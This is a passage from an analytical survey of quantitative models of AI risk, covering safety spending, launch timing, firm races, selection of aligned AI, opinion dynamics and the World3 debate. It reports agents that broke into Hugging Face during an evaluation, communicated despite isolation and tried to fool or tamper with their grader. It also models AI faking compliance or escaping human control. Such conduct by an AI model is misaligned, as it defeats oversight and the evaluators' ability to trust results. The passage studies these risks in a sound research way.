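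Nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk, so Jones repeated the calculation with 10 million random combinations of parameter values. Average spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of cases, but zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was very small or hard to reduce. Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose, such as an extinction risk between 0 and 2 per cent, so they are not the probability that spending is worthwhile. Even so, some spending is justified under a wide range of assumptions.

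### Whose welfare counts

These calculations use an average American. Richer or poorer people would choose differently, even though the same decision applies to everyone. With a 1 per cent yearly risk and risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI for about 11 years instead of 4.5. Someone who consumes twice the average would never start, because a year of that person's life is already worth 13 years of consumption.

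Jones also assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. For workers whose income doesn't rise, no extinction risk is worth taking unless AI improves their lives in some other way.

In Jones's first model, population size and the weight given to the future do not affect the acceptable risk of extinction, because they multiply gains and losses equally. Both matter in the second model. If AI makes consumption infinite without lengthening lives, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent.

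That reversal comes from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. When people live twice as long and births continue as before, far more people are alive at any time, and total welfare becomes enormous. Someone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake would reject the 91 per cent figure. Jones acknowledges that his method treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people consider extinction worse.

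The case for more safety spending doesn't depend on whether opportunity and threat trade off. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that giving overwhelming weight to future people would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which democratic governments could not impose.

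### Waiting for a safer launch

Jones's first model keeps the yearly risk fixed, but he notes that delaying AI may be best while safety research can still reduce the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how long to wait.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. They can expect to live another 40 years on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk of it killing everyone below about 97 per cent.

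Never launching is not the only alternative, however. If safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, the best delay is:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20 per cent | Starting risk 50 per cent | Starting risk 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| 1 per cent | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

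In the second-to-last row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because the gain and the loss from waiting another year are then about equal. Another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch. In the last row, where research is faster, the risk at launch is about 3 per cent.

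The outcome depends heavily on how people value a very long life. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and 1 per cent yearly progress, discounting future years by 3 per cent a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. The 97 per cent figure is also based on counting 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die. He therefore also considers a risk aversion of 0.26 for years of life, which lowers the cutoff to about 93 per cent. At 0.9, the cutoff would be 30 per cent.

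In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation does omit much of what living people care about, including whether their children and the rest of humanity survive them. Bostrom also leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his results aren't enough to decide what a society should do overall.

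Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once people can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then wait a few months to a few years before releasing it. His main models assume the danger comes at launch, which may be too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes the danger of running an existing model as well as the danger of building a stronger one. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates.

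Suppose a company instead puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. Giving up a small part of the benefit removes nearly all of the danger, so the trade-off is mild in this case.

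Such a plan works only if safety research is productive enough. To stay below Gan's limit on monthly danger, the company has to make the final model about 57 times safer, so it must halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes about 17 months. The whole project can last at most 30 months, because a rival could catch up if the delay exceeded a year. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no schedule can satisfy both limits.

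### Can faster progress be safer?

Jones's planner can always avoid the risk by stopping. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because a society that stops developing technology still faces risk from the dangerous technology it already has.

Suppose people face a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until they develop adequate protection. If this takes 50 years, the total risk is about 39 per cent. If they develop everything twice as fast, protection takes 25 years and the total risk is about 22 per cent. They become rich sooner and are more likely to survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety.

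This argument holds only if protection eventually arrives, because otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. It also requires protective technology to speed up along with dangerous technology. And if the danger comes from each new discovery rather than from the time spent living with old ones, making the same discoveries faster leaves the total risk unchanged.

In a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth increases both consumption and safety up to that rate, after which it increases consumption but reduces safety. This could apply to technology as a whole, but it is weaker support for building more capable AI quickly, because much of the danger from AI comes from taking each new step before anyone understands the last one.

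### Who chooses

All these calculations assume that someone chooses for everyone. In practice, companies make many of the decisions. A company that expects a rival to build the same system anyway may see little point in holding back, since doing so would give the rival the profits without removing the danger.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between firms to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. When the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings that AI sooner, but whether this makes the result more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

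Governments have weak incentives too. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), they underinvest in preventing extinction partly because the benefits go to future generations and other countries. A country that pays for safety research also protects countries that pay nothing.

In a race of this kind, the firms as a group do not face a trade-off between opportunity and threat. If they expect even winning to bring a loss, an agreement to slow down would leave them better off and everyone safer, provided they could trust one another to keep it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that making such commitments binding, mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

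## How far the assumptions decide the outcome

A human-AI ecosystem model can have the wrong number in an equation, such as a failure rate that is too low, or the wrong equation altogether. Trying every value of g in the noisy restaurant model would not have revealed that its equation lacked a limit on loudness.

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's parameters to see which change the result, so it deals only with uncertainty about parameter values. To study uncertainty about structure, researchers have to compare models with different equations. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty overlap, because making a structural assumption often amounts to fixing a parameter at zero.

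### 400,000 random draws

Lo and Zhao tested how often selection favours enough helping to sustain humans, meaning that the favoured aligned share exceeds the required one. They drew 400,000 random combinations of values from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Probability of a failure in one AI generation | 0.1 to 5 per cent |
| Cost of helping | 2 to 50 per cent |
| Chance that humans support an AI instance they judge to be aligned | 50 to 100 per cent |
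| Chance that humans misjudge an instance | 0 to 30 per cent |
| Required aligned share | 0.10 to 0.90 |

In the baseline, humans help only after failures and AI cannot restore itself. Lo and Zhao then replaced some of the ranges with more favourable ones or added regular rewards:

| Change | Draws with enough helping |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 per cent |
| Required share between 0.02 and 0.20 | 5.5 per cent |
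| Humans support at least 90 per cent of the instances they judge aligned, and misjudge at most 5 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| Failure probability between 1 and 10 per cent | 11.9 per cent |
| Helping cost between 0.5 and 5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| All four of these | 99.7 per cent |
| Regular reward of 5 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| Regular reward of 20 per cent | 36.4 per cent |

The baseline figure mostly reflects the ranges from which the parameters are drawn. A typical draw has a failure probability of about 0.7 per cent and a helping cost of about 10 per cent. The hedge term, which is the largest aligned share possible without regular rewards, is therefore about 0.07, below the lowest share required in the baseline, 0.10. In about 87 per cent of draws, the hedge term is too small for any level of targeting accuracy to help.

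As with Jones's calculations on safety spending, the percentage depends on the chosen ranges, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading it as a probability. It would be a probability only if the ranges, and the way they drew values from them, reflected knowledge of the real parameters, which nobody has. The figure fell to 1.5 per cent when they drew failure probabilities and costs evenly across their ranges instead of evenly on a logarithmic scale.

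The draws also leave every parameter to chance, although people can choose to evaluate AI more carefully or reward it regularly. Comparing the rows is more useful than reading any one alone. In this model, improving one thing is rarely enough. No change to a single range raises the figure above about 20 per cent, and even when three of the four ranges are changed, the condition still fails in 11 to 37 per cent of draws.

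### Which parameters matter most

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) ranks the parameters of a different model by their influence on the outcome. The model tracks how well humans are doing, how developed AI is, how strong governance is, and how much conflict there is. In it, humans and AI benefit each other, governance restrains conflict, and an imbalance between humans and AI increases it. A coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low.

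The human side of the mutual benefit has the largest influence on this index, with an importance score of 0.241. The AI side scores 0.227, conflict from imbalance 0.215, and the rate at which governance returns to its normal level 0.179. These scores are close, so there is little reason to concentrate on one parameter. For the amount of conflict, however, imbalance is clearly the most important, with a score of 0.608.

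Scores like these depend on how far the analyst lets each parameter vary. A parameter that varies by only 1 per cent will look unimportant even if a larger change would be disastrous. A score can also hide a change of direction. When Chakraborty varied one parameter at a time, strengthening the AI side of the mutual benefit improved coexistence at first, but past a certain point AI dominated and coexistence got worse.

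Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development mattered more than the initial strength of governance. The percentages depend on the chosen starting points, so including more with highly developed AI would have produced more domination. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency, not as measurements of real societies.

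### Five changes of structure

In the opinion model, the modeller sets the AI share. With biases of ±0.5 and a pair coupling of 1, average opinion changes smoothly as that share passes one half. If a hospital instead buys more AI systems when their answer prevails, so that the AI share is 50 per cent plus 30 percentage points times the average opinion, an even split becomes unstable. The slightest majority then grows until the hospital has either about 64 per cent AI and an average opinion of +0.46, or about 36 per cent AI and an average opinion of −0.46. The purchasing rule creates a tipping point that this coupling is too weak to produce on its own.

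AI's dependence on people can matter even more. In the random draws, AI cannot restore itself. Under the conditions of Lo and Zhao's proof about fully dependent AI, humans therefore avoid extinction in every draw, including the 97.6 per cent that fail the test. If AI can outgrow humans without their help, humans die out in the draws that fall short of the required share. This difference barely shows in the sensitivity analysis. When AI can restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, the fraction of draws in which selection favours no helping at all rises only from 92 to 95 per cent.

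The pattern of contact between agents determines whether opinion can jump. Suppose all agents have the same slight bias and a pair coupling of 2. If every agent is in contact with every other, changing the bias from −0.01 to +0.01 moves the average opinion from −0.96 to +0.96. If the agents stand in a line and each agent divides the same coupling between its two neighbours, the average moves only from −0.07 to +0.07.

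Now suppose that 1,000 people never talk to one another but all consult the same AI system. The system and each person pull each other with a strength of 1, so the system tends to adopt the view most of its users hold. The same change in bias then moves the average from −0.77 to +0.77. A single AI agent can thus bring the jump back, at an AI share of only 0.1 per cent.

The assumed speed of selection also affects the outcome. In their simulations, Lo and Zhao used penalties and rewards to make AI mostly aligned, then removed both. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share was still at least 0.87 in the first human generation in all three cases, although selection eventually favoured shares of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. Humans needed a share of at least one third, so the population heading for 0.20 would look safe for a generation. If the model assumed instant adjustment, that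 population would be unsafe from the start.

Finally, both AI and institutions can respond to control. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the number of copies an AI instance leaves if humans judge it to be self-directed. If AI can only comply or refuse, a stronger penalty always makes compliance more attractive. The result changes if AI can also fake compliance or escape human control. Suppose complying reduces an instance's growth by 10 per cent, faking by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and humans misjudge one instance in ten. Selection then favours compliance only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that range, it favours faking, because compliant instances are still penalised when humans misjudge them.

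The penalty itself may weaken as AI becomes more reliable. In another version, humans can punish AI only as far as they keep skills that don't depend on it, and keeping those skills is a burden while AI is working. In one example, the penalty would be 50 per cent if everyone kept their skills, while AI loses 20 per cent by complying, so it does better to comply. If AI fails in 1 per cent of its generations, selection among humans favours keeping the skills. If it fails in only 0.2 per cent, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, only about a third of people keep them. The penalty then falls to about 16 per cent, and AI does better by not complying.

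In Chakraborty's model, too much governance is almost as bad as none. The coexistence index is 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.352 with excessive governance, and 0.320 with none. Excessive governance prevents domination but suppresses useful AI development. Under excessive governance, the system also takes 85 time units to recover from a sudden shock to governance, compared with at most 7.4 for any shock under moderate governance.

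### Working out couplings from opinions

Data could settle some of these questions if modellers solve the inverse problem, which means calculating the couplings from observed opinions instead of the reverse. Contucci and colleagues solved it for the opinion model with one population, which has three unknowns: the bias h, the pair coupling J and the three-way coupling K.

An observer records the average opinion of a group of N agents many times and calculates three statistics. The first, m, is the mean of these averages. Their variance multiplied by N is χ, and their third central moment, which measures how lopsided they are, multiplied by N² is ψ. In a large group with only one stable average opinion,

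K = m/(1 − m²)² + ψ/(2χ³)

J = 1/(1 − m²) − 1/χ − 2Km

h = artanh(m) − Km² − Jm

One of the paper's test cases has K = 0.5, J = 0.3 and h = 0.1, which gives a mean opinion of about 0.16. The mean alone doesn't show whether agents influence one another, because independent agents with a bias of 0.16 would have the same mean. But χ is 1.76, compared with about 0.97 for independent agents, because agents who influence one another tend to change their opinions together. Pair coupling alone could also produce that χ, but ψ would then be about −1.8. It is actually about +3.7, so there must be three-way coupling as well.

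The method needs a lot of data. Contucci and colleagues tested it on simulated groups, mostly of 10,000 agents, and report a precision of a few per cent with 20,000 independent observations. The three-way coupling, K, is harder to estimate than this precision suggests. In one test with groups of 3,000 agents and the same number of observations, the estimate of K was 1.69 ± 0.23 when the true value was 1.67, while the bias was accurate to ±0.004. In large groups the lopsidedness is so small that random noise easily hides it, so K would be easier to estimate from 20,000 committees than from 20,000 large organisations.

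The formulas also become less reliable when a group has two locally stable average opinions, because the observations then form two clusters and the formulas work only within a single cluster. In the same test, the true pair coupling was 0.01. Combining the results from both clusters gave an estimate of −0.11 ± 1.11, while the larger cluster alone gave 0.01 ± 0.06.

Can and Dang consider an easier task, in which someone already knows two of the three parameters and estimates the third from a single observation. As the number of agents N grows, the error usually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), but at the critical points where two stable opinions merge into one, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−3/4). For 10,000 agents, these factors are 0.01 and 0.001. The estimate is more precise at a critical point because the group's opinion there reacts strongly to small changes in the parameter.

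All these methods assume that agents agree because they influence one another, but agents may instead agree because they are looking at the same evidence. Suppose 100 doctors judge the same series of patients without talking to one another, and some patients need surgery more obviously than others. If the push towards operating varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5, the doctors' votes are correlated, and the formulas give a pair coupling above 0.9 even though the true value is zero.

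Researchers would therefore need experiments in which many panels of humans and AI systems judge the same cases. They would randomly assign how many AI systems sit on each panel and who sees whose answers. A model with both humans and AI also has nine unknowns instead of three, and Contucci and colleagues left that version of the inverse problem for future work.

### What the AI populations of 2026 reveal

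Some real AI populations are now large enough to compare with the simulated ones. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. METR described about 1,200 agents interacting in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The first two figures give the size of a population at one moment. To estimate a growth rate, researchers would need counts from several dates, and to estimate a carrying capacity, they would need to see growth slow because of scarce chips, electricity or money. They also can't calculate an AI share from either figure until they decide which people belong to the same population. The figures do show that group sizes in the tens of thousands are realistic inputs for a model such as Crawley and Tanaka's.

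METR reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. Lo and Zhao add that much of the group's activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded it. This makes it reasonable to include faking and escape in a model, but it doesn't show how much growth an AI lineage would give up to do either. The number of messages doesn't measure coupling either, because a message may change nothing.

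The split between the 700 agents that joined and the 500 that didn't is evidence against the extreme assumption that all agents in a group act in unison, but it isn't evidence that they chose independently. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 58 per cent, repeated runs would nearly always produce between about 665 and 735 participants. With a pair coupling of 0.9, the spread would be almost three times as wide. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from one run, but they could from a few dozen if they found a safe way to repeat the evaluation.

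Other parameters are harder to observe. Lo and Zhao know of no series of events that matches their definition of a failure. Even with perfect records, researchers would have to observe 148 AI generations without a failure to rule out a failure probability of 2 per cent per generation with 95 per cent confidence, which would take 74 years at two generations a year. Targeting accuracy is more practical to measure, because researchers could give evaluators a mixture of AI systems whose behaviour the researchers already know and count how often the evaluators support the right ones.

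### World3 and its critics

The same dispute arose over an earlier long-run simulation, World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report commissioned by the Club of Rome. World3 links population, industrial output, food, raw materials and pollution, and in its standard run growth ends in collapse during the twenty-first century. It grew out of an earlier model that Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *World Dynamics*. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, *The Limits to Growth* has sold 10 million copies.

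In his 1973 paper *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, the economist William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn his model's relationships from data. He also found that simple changes to its assumptions about population, technology or the substitution of one resource for another made its projections much more optimistic.

In an interview in Oltmans (1973), *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen*, a Japanese collection of conversations about the book, Nordhaus credited the modellers with making explicit and quantitative what most people had held only as vague impressions. But he compared their method to announcing that cancer will disappear within fifty years because a computer model predicts it, when the model came from someone who had "just thought about the problem".

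An invented example shows why technology matters so much in this dispute. Suppose the world has enough of a raw material for 250 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by 3 per cent a year in line with output. The material runs out after about 71 years. If the stock is twice as large, it lasts about 92 years, so even an error that large delays exhaustion by only about two decades. But if each unit of output also needs 4 per cent less material every year, total use falls by about 1 per cent a year and the original stock never runs out. Someone who varied only the size of the stock would conclude that exhaustion was inevitable.

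*The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) replies to Nordhaus. Such arguments are difficult to settle with historical data because an equation may describe how income affects births with everything else held constant, while in the data everything changes at once. A mismatch between the two doesn't prove the equation wrong. An article on the website Resilience also defends Forrester, arguing that economists tend to expect smooth, gradual change, while real systems can crash. Both sides were therefore defending a model structure, and better parameter estimates could not have settled the dispute.

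Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined two modified versions of the model and concluded that its creators had overstated its suitability as a policy tool. After two more decades of growth, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, placed the book in a long cycle of pessimism going back to Malthus.

Later comparisons with data were more favorable to World3. In 2008 Graham Turner found that thirty years of data had stayed close to the standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that newer data fitted two other scenarios best. One ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other avoids collapse through new technology. The same data could fit both because the scenarios had hardly begun to diverge, so after fifty years of reasonable agreement it was still unclear whether the model was right about collapse, its most important prediction.

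American Scientist (2012) asks how World3's method differs from that of climate models, which policymakers take more seriously. Part of the answer is that much of a climate model rests on physical laws that scientists can test separately, while World3 depends heavily on its modellers' judgement about how societies behave. Human-AI ecosystem models are closer to World3 in this respect, and there aren't decades of data to compare them with.

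A model's close match with the growth of AI over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence for its assumptions. As long as people repair every system that fails, a model in which AI depends on people may predict the same growth as one in which AI can sustain itself. Researchers could distinguish the two much sooner by running an experiment in a secure environment where nobody repairs failed systems.
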